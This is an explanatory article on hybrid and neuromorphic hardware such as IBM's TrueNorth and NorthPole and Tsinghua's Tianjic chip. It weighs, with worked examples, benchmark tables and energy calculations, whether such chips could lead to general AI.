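# Hybrid neural hardware as a route to general AI

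## What hybrid hardware is and what leading to general AI could mean

Hybrid hardware runs two different kinds of computation as one system. One part is a large network of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. The other is usually rules, search procedures, memory operations or control logic that people wrote, though in some machines it is a second kind of neural network. Groups at IBM, Intel, Tsinghua University and the University of Manchester have built such chips. Some of the engineers describe the work as a route to general AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks it was not built for.

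Hybrid neural hardware takes its inspiration from the brain. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Advancing brain-inspired computing with hybrid neural networks* that only the human brain combines advanced general intelligence with very low power consumption, and they conclude that borrowing from it could help narrow AI become general. That leaves open which features of the brain are worth borrowing. Two terms help distinguish the candidates. The *neural substrate* is the physical medium, silicon or living tissue, in which the connected units operate. *Designed structure* is whatever people built into the system, as opposed to what it learned from data.

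### Two kinds of unit

Today's language models are artificial neural networks (ANNs), whose units pass on numbers at every step. An ANN unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the sum. One common activation outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With that activation, a unit with inputs 1.0 and 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 on each computes 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and passes on 0.6. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are useful.

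A spiking neural network (SNN) can have the same wiring and the same weighted sums. Its units treat the sum differently: they store it up as charge and send all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, trace the most widely used version, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, to 1907, when Louis Lapicque ran current into the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch. At each step the unit

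- loses a fixed fraction of the charge it already holds (the leak),
- adds the new weighted input,
- compares the total with a threshold, and
- if the total is above the threshold, sends a spike and resets.

In symbols, $U_t = \beta U_{t-1} + I_t$, with a spike whenever $U_t > \theta$. Here $U$ is the charge, $\beta$ the leak factor (the fraction that survives each step), $I$ the weighted input and $\theta$ the threshold. Suppose the leak factor is 0.9, the threshold is 1.0, and the unit receives 0.6 at every step:

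| Step | Charge left after leak | Input | New charge | Spiking unit sends | ANN unit sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 1.14 | a spike, then resets to 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 1.14 | a spike, then resets to 0 | 0.6 |

Some designs subtract the threshold from the charge after a spike instead of resetting the charge to zero. This leaves 0.14 after the first spike and brings the charge to 0.726 at step 3. Eshraghian and colleagues find that networks can perform better with this version, but they call the reason an open question.

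The leak also keeps the unit from responding to weak signals. *Integration of Leaky-Integrate-and-Fire-Neurons in Deep Learning Architectures* (2020) derives the level a steady input must exceed for a leaky unit to fire. With the numbers above, that level is 0.1 per step. An input of 0.08 raises the charge towards 0.8, where leak and input balance, so the unit never fires, whereas the ANN unit would have transmitted the 0.08 every time.

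Since every spike is identical, the information has to lie in how often spikes come, or exactly when. Spikes can save energy because each one counts as 1, so the receiving unit can read out the stored weight without multiplying, and a silent unit sends nothing. The savings depend on hardware that can skip work when units are silent. But spikes also make training harder. Networks are usually trained by following the slope of the error as the weights change, and an all-or-nothing spike has no useful slope, so engineers have to substitute an approximate one. Converting ordinary data into spikes also loses information, and Eshraghian and colleagues warn that it almost always reduces accuracy.

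### Processors, memory and the traffic between them

Many large AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made for drawing 3D scenes. According to the programming guide from NVIDIA, which makes many of them, a conventional central processor runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands more slowly but gets much more done in total. This suits neural networks because the units in a layer can all compute their weighted sums at the same time.

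GPUs still have an older problem called the *von Neumann bottleneck*, which is the time and energy lost in moving data between memory and processor. The standard computer design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, keeps data in a memory and does the arithmetic in a separate processor, so every weight has to travel from one to the other before the processor can use it. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (Foradori, Auslender and colleagues, 2026) reports that in advanced chips moving the data often takes more energy than the arithmetic itself. Memory is also falling further behind, because the computing speed of server chips has roughly tripled every two years, while the rate at which main memory can deliver data has grown about 1.6-fold over the same period. Over a decade, those rates compound to about 240-fold for arithmetic and 10-fold for memory.

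*In-memory computing* addresses the problem by doing arithmetic inside the memory array. In one common design, each memory device stores a weight as its electrical conductance. The input is applied as a voltage, and the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many devices add up on a shared wire, so the total current gives the weighted sum of an ANN unit without moving any weights. IBM Research's *The hardware behind analog AI* describes a chip called Fusion that runs an ANN using phase-change memory, one of several suitable technologies. The World Economic Forum (2026) includes any design that computes in or very near the memory array among the responses to this problem, and notes that there is no single way to build them.

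Neuromorphic engineering copies biology more closely. Carver Mead pioneered it in the late 1980s, when early projects built analogue circuits that imitated neurons, the retina and the cochlea. The term *neuromorphic chip* now covers any chip whose layout or signalling is inspired by the nervous system, including fully digital ones.

In-memory and neuromorphic chips are not necessarily hybrid, since either can run a single ordinary neural network without rules or search. An energy saving on such a chip is evidence only about its circuits.

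### Three things called hybrid

The word "hybrid" covers at least three arrangements in this field, and a good result for one may have little bearing on the others.

Liu and colleagues use "hybrid" to mean a chip that runs both an ANN and an SNN. Their example is Tsinghua's Tianjic chip of 2019. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* explains that Tianjic reuses the same circuits for both kinds of network. The hope is that ANNs contribute precise, dense computation while SNNs contribute memory of recent events and sensitivity to timing. Because ANNs output numbers and SNNs output spikes, the two need a converter, which engineers can either design by hand or train. Liu and colleagues compare the pairing to the two types of semiconductor that together make a transistor, and suggest that it could be a building block for advanced general AI. The analogy gives no reason to expect that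 combining these two networks will produce anything as consequential as the transistor.

Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, likened conventional computers to the "left-brain", fast and symbolic, and IBM's TrueNorth chip to the "right-brain", slow and good at recognising patterns. Pulliam-Moore, reporting on TrueNorth for the American broadcaster PBS, described a future computer in which a TrueNorth chip would sit next to a traditional processor and handle tasks that depend on context. In such a computer, programmers can give the conventional processor as much or as little designed structure as they like.

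**A *neuro-symbolic system* joins a learned neural network to rules, search or symbolic memory.** As Foradori and colleagues describe it, symbolic computing applies explicit rules to discrete symbols held at known addresses in memory, whereas a neural network's result comes from many simple units acting together. The most familiar similar system today is a language model that calls on separate programs for tasks it does poorly. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that current models can do this. The software designed to give such a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks is its *harness*. All of this can run on GPUs and ordinary processors.

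The statement "hybrids lead to general AI" can combine two separate claims, that general AI needs designed structure and that it needs new hardware. A chip like Tianjic could support the hardware claim without containing any rules or search, since people can train both of its networks from data. A language model with a calculator and a search engine could support the structure claim, and if it succeeded on standard processors, it would be evidence against the hardware claim.

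### What counts as general AI

Definitions of general AI differ enough that the same machine could qualify under one and not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not settle the disagreement, partly because the word "intelligence" expresses a judgement of worth as well as a description.

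*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats AGI as a family of concepts and lists eight of them. OpenAI's charter requires AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition requires AI to equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires only that AI can automate nearly all of AI research. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is closer to the everyday idea. The paper tests for this with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people.

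*A framework for the general design and computation of hybrid neural networks*, a paper by researchers who build such networks, describes general AI as excelling where data are scarce, problems are poorly defined, knowledge is incomplete, conditions keep changing and more than one system is involved. Liu and colleagues say SNNs are good at changing, sequential tasks in noisy settings, and ANNs at fixed, specific tasks without noise. Together, these descriptions come close to making hybrid networks a route to general AI by definition. They also undersell ANNs, because language models are ANNs and the tasks people give them are neither fixed nor specific.

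The disagreement became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had given a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's article collects opposing opinions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, believes a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person does and would not need vast computing power to answer a simple query.

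One of the figures in the AGI Society's report bears directly on hybrids. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard harness. It scored 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times. Anyone who asks whether "the AI" is general therefore has to decide first whether the harness is part of it. (The organisers also caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.)

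### Four readings of "could lead to"

Even with a fixed definition, the claim that hybrid hardware could lead to general AI can be read in four ways, and each needs different evidence. All four readings apply to both designed structure and new hardware.

The weakest reading of "leading to general AI" is that a hybrid machine could be generally intelligent. This is also the hardest reading to deny. Both kinds of unit do simple arithmetic, and we know of no reason why adding rules or a second network to them would prevent general intelligence. But that isn't evidence that anyone knows how to build such a machine. Demonstrating general intelligence would require one machine to handle a wide range of tasks that its builders had not prepared it for, and success on a few tasks chosen in advance would not be enough.

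One possible claim is that hybrid hardware is necessary, meaning that general AI cannot come about without it. A single counterexample would refute this claim. For example, a generally intelligent system on standard GPUs would show that new hardware is unnecessary, and one with no designed structure beyond the network itself would show that such structure is unnecessary. A successful hybrid would not establish the claim, because another design might have succeeded too.

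On the *sooner* reading, a hybrid only has to reach general AI before the alternatives would. The evidence has to be comparative, so a working hybrid alone would not count for or against this reading. Relevant evidence would be, for instance, that a hybrid learns new abilities with less data or less engineering effort than a plain network does, and that the advantage persists as both grow.

Leading to general AI could mean that the hybrid runs it with less energy, time or money, whoever builds it first and by whatever method. Most published results for neuromorphic chips are about savings of this kind. A fair test of these savings also requires comparing the chip with a good conventional one that does the same task equally well. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the moment a capability first exists and its spread into widely used products. More efficient hardware clearly helps with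 the spread, but it brings the first general AI closer only if a shortage of energy, time or money is the obstacle.

Some calculations that an ordinary computer could do in principle would take too much power to be practical. Modha's example is a simulation with a hundred trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has. It occupied 96 racks of a supercomputer and still ran 1,500 times slower than real time. Modha estimated that running it in real time would take 12 gigawatts, whereas a brain uses 20 watts. If general AI required a simulation like that, a more efficient chip would be a practical necessity. But the estimate dates from 2014 and concerns one way of imitating a brain, and general AI may not need to imitate a brain. Bach's standard includes efficiency in the definition of intelligence, so a machine that needed gigawatts would fail it however well it answered.

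Each machine, from TrueNorth to language models with tools, must be judged separately on all four readings. If a chip uses a hundredth of the energy on one task, that is evidence for "cheaper" but not yet for the other three.

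## IBM's TrueNorth and its successor NorthPole

IBM unveiled TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons, in August 2014. IBM developed it under SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* describes the aim as reverse-engineering the brain's computational abilities and building a computer that could sense, perceive, act and understand. By the time of the unveiling, DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's part of SyNAPSE. IBM and its partners ultimately wanted a shoebox-sized machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) that ran on one kilowatt.

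IBM and several universities won the contract in 2008. According to EDACafe (2019), Modha's team spent the next couple of years studying neuroscience, especially the macaque brain, and running simulations on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. In 2010 the team began building two small prototype chips. One had 262,144 programmable synapses, and the other had 65,536 synapses that could learn from their own activity, as Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember* reported.

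### Inside one core

TrueNorth consists of 4,096 copies of a small circuit that IBM calls a neurosynaptic core. Each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons, and a grid called the crossbar in which every input line crosses every neuron. Time on the chip advances in ticks, normally a thousand per second. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, describe how a spike passes through a core:

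1. The spike arrives on one of the 256 input lines.
2. The line crosses all 256 neurons. The synapse at each crossing is either on or off, and the spike reaches only the neurons whose synapse is on.
3. A table sets how much the spike counts. Each input line belongs to one of four types, and each neuron has a table of four whole numbers between −255 and 255, one for each type.
4. The neuron adds up everything that arrived in that tick, together with a constant leak, and adds the total to the charge it already holds.
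5. If the charge has reached the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. A router carries the new spike to one input line on one core, which may be the same core or any other.

In symbols, step 4 is $V(t+1) = V(t) + \sum_i x_i(t)\,w_i + L$, where $V$ is the charge, $x_i$ is 1 if a spike came in on line $i$ and 0 if not, $w_i$ is the strength from the table and $L$ is the leak. The leak is a fixed positive or negative whole number, not a fraction of the charge.

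For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 5, a leak of −1, a charge of 1, and a table that gives +3 for lines of type 1 and −2 for lines of type 2. If two spikes from type 1 lines and one from a type 2 line arrive in the same tick, the charge becomes 1 + 3 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 4, and the neuron does not fire. If one more type 1 spike arrives in the next tick, the charge becomes 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, so the neuron fires and resets to 0.

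TrueNorth stores its synapse settings inside each core, beside the neurons that use them, so only spikes travel between cores. This avoids the von Neumann bottleneck, and it is the only feature of the design that IBM has kept throughout.

TrueNorth has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each, or 1,048,576 neurons in total. Each neuron has 256 possible inputs, so the chip has 268,435,456 synapses. IBM usually gives this as 256 million because it rounds the number of neurons to one million. Merolla, Arthur and colleagues built the chip from 5.4 billion transistors and described it in *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014).

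### Power, and what IBM compared it with

Modha said the chip consumed 70 milliwatts. The abstract of the 2014 paper, reprinted in History of Information's *IBM and Cornell University Announce the First Production-Scale Neuromorphic Computing Chip*, gives a figure of 63 milliwatts for processing 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames per second. That is about 2 millijoules per frame. Intel processors of the time drew between 35 and 140 watts.

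In 2014, IBM and its partners had the TrueNorth chip pick out people, cyclists and other objects in a video clip, then ran the same kind of network in a simulator on a general-purpose microprocessor. Scientific American reports that the simulator used 176,000 times as much energy and took 100 times as long to process each frame. These figures imply that it drew about 1,760 times as much power. That fits the estimate in Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* (2014) that a conventional chip would use a thousand or more times as much energy each second.

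The comparison favors TrueNorth, though, because simulating a million spiking neurons one after another is about the least efficient way for a microprocessor to do the job. To find cyclists in a video, an ordinary computer would normally run a program suited to its own hardware. The ratio of 176,000 therefore measures how inefficiently a microprocessor simulates TrueNorth, and doesn't show how much energy TrueNorth saves on finding cyclists.

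### The exact match with Compass

IBM needed a simulator to design the TrueNorth chip. In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues describe this simulator, which ran on many processors at once and reproduced the TrueNorth architecture in software. They also wrote a compiler that mapped a network of long-distance pathways in the macaque brain onto TrueNorth cores. Modha said the chip and simulator correspond one-to-one at the level of spikes, meaning that both produce the same spikes when given the same input.

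This let the team write applications long before the first chips came back from the factory, and check the chip's logic against the simulator's. Modha (2026), in *False Positives and False Negatives*, estimates that a mistake in a design sent for manufacture means losing a year and the budget. Before TrueNorth went to Samsung's factory, Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who could find a bug, and nobody did.

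Because the Compass simulator matches TrueNorth, an ordinary computer can compute anything the chip can, only more slowly and with more energy. So if a network on TrueNorth ever showed general intelligence, the same network in Compass would show it too.

### Two half-brains

In his August 2014 post, Modha called conventional computers the "left brain" and TrueNorth the "right brain". This division of labour stems in large part from the chip's design. TrueNorth turns one stream of spikes into another and has no natural way to run an ordinary program. Modha compared compiling C++ for it to using a hammer on a screw. IBM therefore created a new programming language for the chip, along with libraries and a teaching curriculum. Programs written as explicit rules would be easier to run on a conventional processor.

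The post also expressed a more specific hope, that the technology would become part of IBM's Watson. Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011 by searching a database of facts and estimating its confidence in each answer, so it had a lot of designed structure. Steve Furber of the University of Manchester, who leads a rival neuromorphic project, told Science News that "some really interesting capabilities will emerge" if brain-inspired computing could enhance Watson.

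Modha wrote that the chip could join other technologies in systems that "learn, reason and help humans make better decisions". This was the closest the TrueNorth project came to a claim about general AI, and IBM offered no experiment to support it. Modha's post did not specify what information the chip and the other technologies would exchange, which would control the other, or how to train the combined system. These are the hard problems in building a neuro-symbolic system, and a chip that recognises patterns well does not solve them.

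Modha called TrueNorth "a direction and not a destination", and wrote that IBM had built a computer inspired by the brain rather than "the brain, or any brain".

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, criticized the chip in an email to journalists, which John Markoff quoted in the New York Times article *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014). LeCun called the chip "very limited in many ways" and said its performance was "not what it seems". He said the test with moving pedestrians and cars "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He accepted that special-purpose chips for neural networks could be useful, but he had doubts about IBM's design and about whether it would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors.

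Several neuroscientists and computer scientists disputed this. Terrence Sejnowski compared TrueNorth to the first transistor, presumably because it also mattered more as a beginning than as a product. But an early device that leads to nothing can look the same, so the comparison is little evidence that TrueNorth would lead to something better.

LeCun made the objection more specific at a later talk. According to *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015), written by a member of the audience, he faulted spiking approaches like TrueNorth for doing poorly on the field's standard datasets and beating no existing benchmark. The writer found this ironic, since LeCun had worked on convolutional networks for two decades while they failed to beat benchmarks either. TrueNorth's results were still poor, but the writer's point is fair because poor early results are weak evidence of how well a method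 will eventually perform.

### IBM's answer

IBM replied by running convolutional networks, LeCun's speciality, on the standard datasets. A convolutional network slides many small filters over an image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of one patch at a time, and the next layer applies its own filters to the results. These networks normally use 32-bit weights and signals, whereas TrueNorth uses one-bit spikes and very coarse weights. Esser and colleagues overcame this mismatch by training networks to work within the chip's limits from the start.

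Each weight could take only three values, −1, 0 and +1. TrueNorth cannot store such a weight directly, so a pair of synapses represents it. A neuron and an identical copy of it send the same spike to two input lines on the target core, one counted as +1 and the other as −1. Switching on only the first synapse gives a weight of +1, switching on only the second gives −1, and leaving both off gives 0. Because each signal takes up two input lines, a neuron can receive at most 128 different signals.

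Three-valued weights are awkward to train because training makes many tiny changes. Esser and colleagues applied these changes to a hidden, high-precision version of each weight, while the network itself used the rounded version. A weight of 0 became +1 when its hidden value reached 0.6 and returned to 0 only when the hidden value fell to 0.4, which stopped it from switching rapidly back and forth. They also replaced the spike's missing slope with one that is largest at the firing point and decreases on either side.

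All the training took place on ordinary GPUs. The team then loaded the finished networks onto TrueNorth and tested them on eight sets of images and sounds:

| Task | Best conventional result | TrueNorth, one chip | TrueNorth, largest network | Items per second, one chip | Power, one chip (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR10) | 91.73% | 83.41% | 89.32% | 1,249 | 204.4 |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR100) | 65.43% | 55.64% | 65.48% | 1,526 | 207.8 |
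| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.08% | 96.66% | 97.46% | 2,526 | 256.5 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.46% | 96.50% | 97.21% | 1,615 | 200.6 |
| Company logos (Flickr-Logos32) | 93.70% | 85.70% | 90.39% | 1,775 | 171.7 |
| Is anyone speaking? (VAD) | 95.00% | 95.42% | 97.00% | 1,539 | 26.1 |
| Speech sounds, boundaries given (TIMIT) | 83.30% | 79.16% | 81.96% | 2,610 | 142.6 |
| Speech sounds, no boundaries (TIMIT) | 72.10% | 71.17% | 73.46% | 2,107 | 165.9 |

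On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the logos, a single chip was 8 to 10 percentage points behind the best conventional result, so Esser and colleagues are generous in saying that one chip comes within a few percent on almost all of the tasks. On CIFAR10 it made twice as many errors (16.6% against 8.3%). The largest networks did much better and beat the best conventional results on three of the eight tasks. But most of those networks needed several chips, up to about eight, and IBM simulated them because it did not yet have the hardware to connect the chips.

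TrueNorth's power use is still impressively low. The chip recognises 1,249 CIFAR10 images per second at 204 milliwatts, or about 0.16 millijoules per image. This figure excludes the camera, communication with the chip, and the network's first layer, which turns the image's colours into spikes before they enter the chip.

Esser and colleagues configured TrueNorth's neurons so that their charge returned to zero at the end of every tick, whether or not they had fired. This let the chip start a new image every tick, but it also removed the memory of recent input that is supposed to distinguish a spiking neuron. The chip was effectively running an artificial neural network whose units output 0 or 1, and it achieved its best benchmark results this way, using unusually little energy.

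The paper argues that a flexible design had proved valuable. IBM fixed TrueNorth's specification in 2011, a year before convolutional networks returned to prominence, and the chip could still run them. This answers LeCun's complaint about standard datasets, but it is only slight evidence about general AI, since each dataset had its own network, trained beforehand for that one task.

### What the chip could not do

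The most important thing missing was learning. TrueNorth ran networks that people had trained elsewhere, and nothing that happened on the chip changed its synapses. One of the 2011 prototypes had learning synapses, and two of the words behind the name SyNAPSE are "adaptive" and "plastic". In the 2014 post Modha only envisioned adding this ability to a later generation. For a supposed route to general AI it is a serious gap, because tasks a machine was not built for are the ones it would have to learn. (Today's language models do not change their weights in use either, but they can pick up a new task from text in front of them. The TrueNorth networks of 2016 sorted images and sounds into fixed categories.)

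The wiring was also restrictive. Lecture slides from the University of Utah list three constraints: four synaptic weights, 256 inputs to a neuron, and one destination for its output. A neuron that had to reach several cores needed copies of itself, and each copy used up another neuron. Brian Van Essen's group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got networks to run on TrueNorth, but he told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that choosing the right network and moving it over was still "a challenge" (*Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*).

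In the same article, Bill Dally, the chief scientist of NVIDIA, disputed the energy advantage itself. He said that the TrueNorth demonstrations used a very early and inaccurate version of deep learning, and that the advantage disappears once accuracy is considered. Dally had an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no figures for the claim. But the CIFAR10 result shows why the objection is reasonable, because a conventional chip could also save energy by running a smaller network if twice as many errors were acceptable.

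IBM had sounded more confident the year before. Feldman (2016), in *IBM Finds Killer App for TrueNorth Neuromorphic Chip*, presented image recognition with deep networks as the application TrueNorth had lacked. By late 2016, more than 130 people at over 40 universities and research centres were using the chip. Furber thought that neuromorphic systems in general had fairly small user bases, and that nobody had shown a high-volume application in which they beat the alternative.

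The machines also stayed far smaller than IBM had planned. By 2014 Modha's team had built systems with 16 million neurons, and he was aiming for a rack of 4,096 chips with 4 billion neurons and 1 trillion synapses, drawing about 4 kilowatts. Even that rack would have used 400 times as much power per synapse as the shoebox-sized machine that was SyNAPSE's goal. In a 2019 retrospective, Modha described a 64-chip system with 64 million neurons as the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built. It had one sixty-fourth as many neurons as the planned rack.

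### NorthPole gives up the spikes

IBM described its next chip, NorthPole, in *Science* in October 2023. Modha told Defense One (2023) that the team had set out to "optimize every joule of energy, every capital cost of a transistor" and every clock cycle, but did not include imitating neurons among these goals.

According to a comparison in The Next Platform, a trade publication, NorthPole keeps TrueNorth's central idea of spreading memory across the cores so that each one holds the weights it works on. Two networks connect NorthPole's cores, one for short distances and one for long, and IBM says the brain's grey and white matter inspired them. NorthPole drops TrueNorth's spikes and the crossbar's imitation synapses and axons. Its cores do ordinary vector and matrix arithmetic on low-precision numbers.

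| | TrueNorth (2014) | NorthPole (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 5.4 billion | 22 billion |
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | 12 nm |
| Cores | 4,096 | 256 |
| Signals between units | One-bit spikes | Numbers, usually of 2, 4 or 8 bits |
| Timing | No conventional clock; 1,000 ticks per second | Clock of 25 to 425 MHz |
| Where the weights are | Inside each core | Inside each core |
| Where training happens | On other computers | On other computers |

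The Next Platform thought it "a bit of a stretch" to call NorthPole's design inspired by TrueNorth, and saw more resemblance to AI chips from the start-ups Graphcore, SambaNova and Cerebras. NorthPole is an ANN chip with unusually placed memory, and does not fit any of the field's three kinds of hybrid.

IBM says NorthPole is about 4,000 times as fast as TrueNorth on two standard image tests. It also processed 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100, a GPU with a similar manufacturing process, a similar area and almost as many transistors. This is a much better comparison than the 2014 one with the simulator, because each chip did the job in its own way and the two differed mainly in design. NorthPole processed five times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's newer H100, which uses a 4-nanometre process.

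NorthPole is efficient partly because it runs a fixed sequence of operations that does not depend on the data, so it never has to predict the next operation or wait for memory. This suits a neural network of fixed shape very well, since the network performs the same multiplications for every image. Most search procedures choose each step based on earlier results, so a hybrid system would presumably have to run them on another processor.

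### A rack that runs language models

When NorthPole appeared, IBM had not yet tried it on language models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Two years later, in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) filled a rack with 18 ordinary servers holding 288 NorthPole cards and used it to run Granite 3.3, an IBM language model with 8 billion parameters.

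The model has 40 layers, and each layer occupies two cards. Four more cards handle the output, so one running copy of the model takes 84 cards. The rack holds three copies. Each card keeps its share of the weights permanently in its own memory, so the cards pass along only the small set of numbers that each layer sends to the next. Every user receives a new token (a word or piece of a word) every 2.8 milliseconds.

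Shrinking the weights to 4 bits did not lower the model's average score over 19 benchmarks, which was 56.8 on NorthPole and 56.4 in the original version. To achieve this, the team had to retrain the shrunken model for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs. NorthPole still depends on GPUs for any learning.

DeBole and colleagues report that the rack consumes 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of the model "with 28 simultaneous users", which could mean 28 users in all or 28 for each copy. The energy per token depends on which is meant. A user who gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds receives about 357 per second, so 28 users together receive about 10,000. This is close to the 10,341 tokens per second that the team measured from a single copy serving 28 users. The full rack therefore serves 84 users, at about 30,000 tokens per second.

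The team also measured the power of one copy, with its six servers, at 10.0 kilowatts. (The 30 kilowatts for the rack is three times this measurement.) So the energy per token is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \text{ joules per second}}{10{,}341 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 0.97 \text{ joules}.$$

Anyone who took the 28 users to be the total for the rack would get about 3 joules, three times too much.

The figure of one joule per token is specific to this set-up. The chips also have to store the model's working data for each conversation, so doubling the permitted length of a conversation halves the number of users to 14. Output falls to 5,098 tokens per second, and if the power stays the same, each token then takes about 2 joules. A smaller model uses far less energy per token. Modha, in *About Me*, gives 500,000 tokens per second for a rack running 18 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 30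 kilowatts, or 0.06 joules per token. For one server running a model of that size, DeBole and colleagues cite 28,356 tokens per second at 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, but that power figure covers only the NorthPole cards, not the rest of the server.

Modha states that NorthPole is 70 times more energy efficient than GPUs at the same latency, or wait for each token. GPUs work most efficiently when they handle many requests together, which makes each user wait longer. A GPU that has to match NorthPole's very short wait cannot do this and wastes much of its capacity. The factor of 70 is therefore relevant to someone who needs answers at that speed, but the advantage would be smaller for someone who can wait. DeBole and colleagues do not report a GPU running the same 8-billion-parameter model for comparison.

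Model size is the other difficulty, because everything has to fit in the chips' own memory, and each chip has only 192 megabytes for weights and intermediate results. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 500 gigabytes for the weights alone, which would fill about 2,600 chips, or nine racks. Serving users would take more memory for intermediate results. DeBole and colleagues aim the system at small models for business and argue that these are often a better choice than the largest ones. That may be right for many companies, but the most general AI systems so far have been large models, which NorthPole suits least.

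The rack does contain a version of the two half-brains. Each server has conventional Intel processors beside its NorthPole cards to handle work that is not neural, such as cutting the user's text into tokens, but this is not symbolic reasoning. Whatever generality Granite has came from its training on GPUs, and it scores about the same with or without NorthPole. The rack is evidence that new hardware can run a language model quickly and cheaply, but it has no bearing on whether such hardware could make one more intelligent.

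### After SyNAPSE

Modha has changed how he explains the motive for the chips. In 2014 he introduced TrueNorth by comparing the brain with a supercomputer. In November 2025 he told the journal PNAS that the team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by "the intrinsic mathematical potential of the architecture". IBM got its best results after it stopped copying neurons and kept only the idea of putting memory where the computing happens. NorthPole's success is therefore weak evidence that engineers should copy the brain more closely.

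Modha left IBM in July 2026, 22 years after founding its brain-inspired computing group. He put the project's funding from the US military and its research agencies since 2008 at more than $225 million. In August he started a company, about which he has written only "Nothing to see here" on his blog. NorthPole had more than 100 users by then, and in June MIT Lincoln Laboratory had reported testing it in flight. IBM has not turned NorthPole into a mass-market product, and DeBole and colleagues still called it a research prototype in late 2025. In his farewell post, Modha looked back on three chips, the Golden Gate prototype, TrueNorth and NorthPole, and did not announce another.

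## Tsinghua's Tianjic chip

Pei, Deng and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced the Tianjic chip in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, published in *Nature* in August 2019, and showed it steering a riderless bicycle. They put general AI in the paper's title, whereas IBM had only hinted at it as a goal for TrueNorth.

### Two traditions on one platform

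Pei and colleagues start from two research traditions. In computer science, researchers run explicit algorithms on computers, and the leading method is the ANN. In neuroscience, they try to mimic the cerebral cortex closely, usually with SNNs. Both approaches can solve specialised problems when data are plentiful but struggle with complex, changing problems where information is uncertain or incomplete, so researchers have begun to mix them. Pei and colleagues conclude that the development of general AI is slowed because the two approaches use incompatible machines, and they propose a single platform that runs both.

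They say an AGI system needs at least four features:

1. It supports vast and complex neural networks that can represent rich relationships in space and time.
2. It supports networks with many kinds of layout, including hierarchies, and does not confine them to one specialised structure.
3. It supports a wide range of models, algorithms and ways of coding signals.
4. It lets several specialised networks, each designed for a different task, work together in parallel.

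All four features concern what a computer can run. None requires the computer to learn or to cope with a task nobody prepared it for, so a machine could have all four without being intelligent at all. They might still be necessary, but Pei and colleagues do not test whether a system lacking one would fall short.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that incompatible machines slow progress, because GPUs already run both kinds of network. In *End-to-End Implementation of Various Hybrid Neural Networks*, a later paper from the same centre, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that researchers had mainly used GPUs and ordinary processors to study hybrid networks. They argue that dedicated hardware would be more efficient and so speed up this research. That is plausible, but it reduces the obstacle to inefficiency and inconvenience.

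Lei Deng, one of the chip's designers, predicted in UCSB's *Combined Intelligence* (2019) that the neuroscience approach would be the future, although the computer-science approach was very successful at the time. So far the computer-science approach has stayed ahead. GPT-6 Astra and the other systems that people now call general are language models, which are ANNs.
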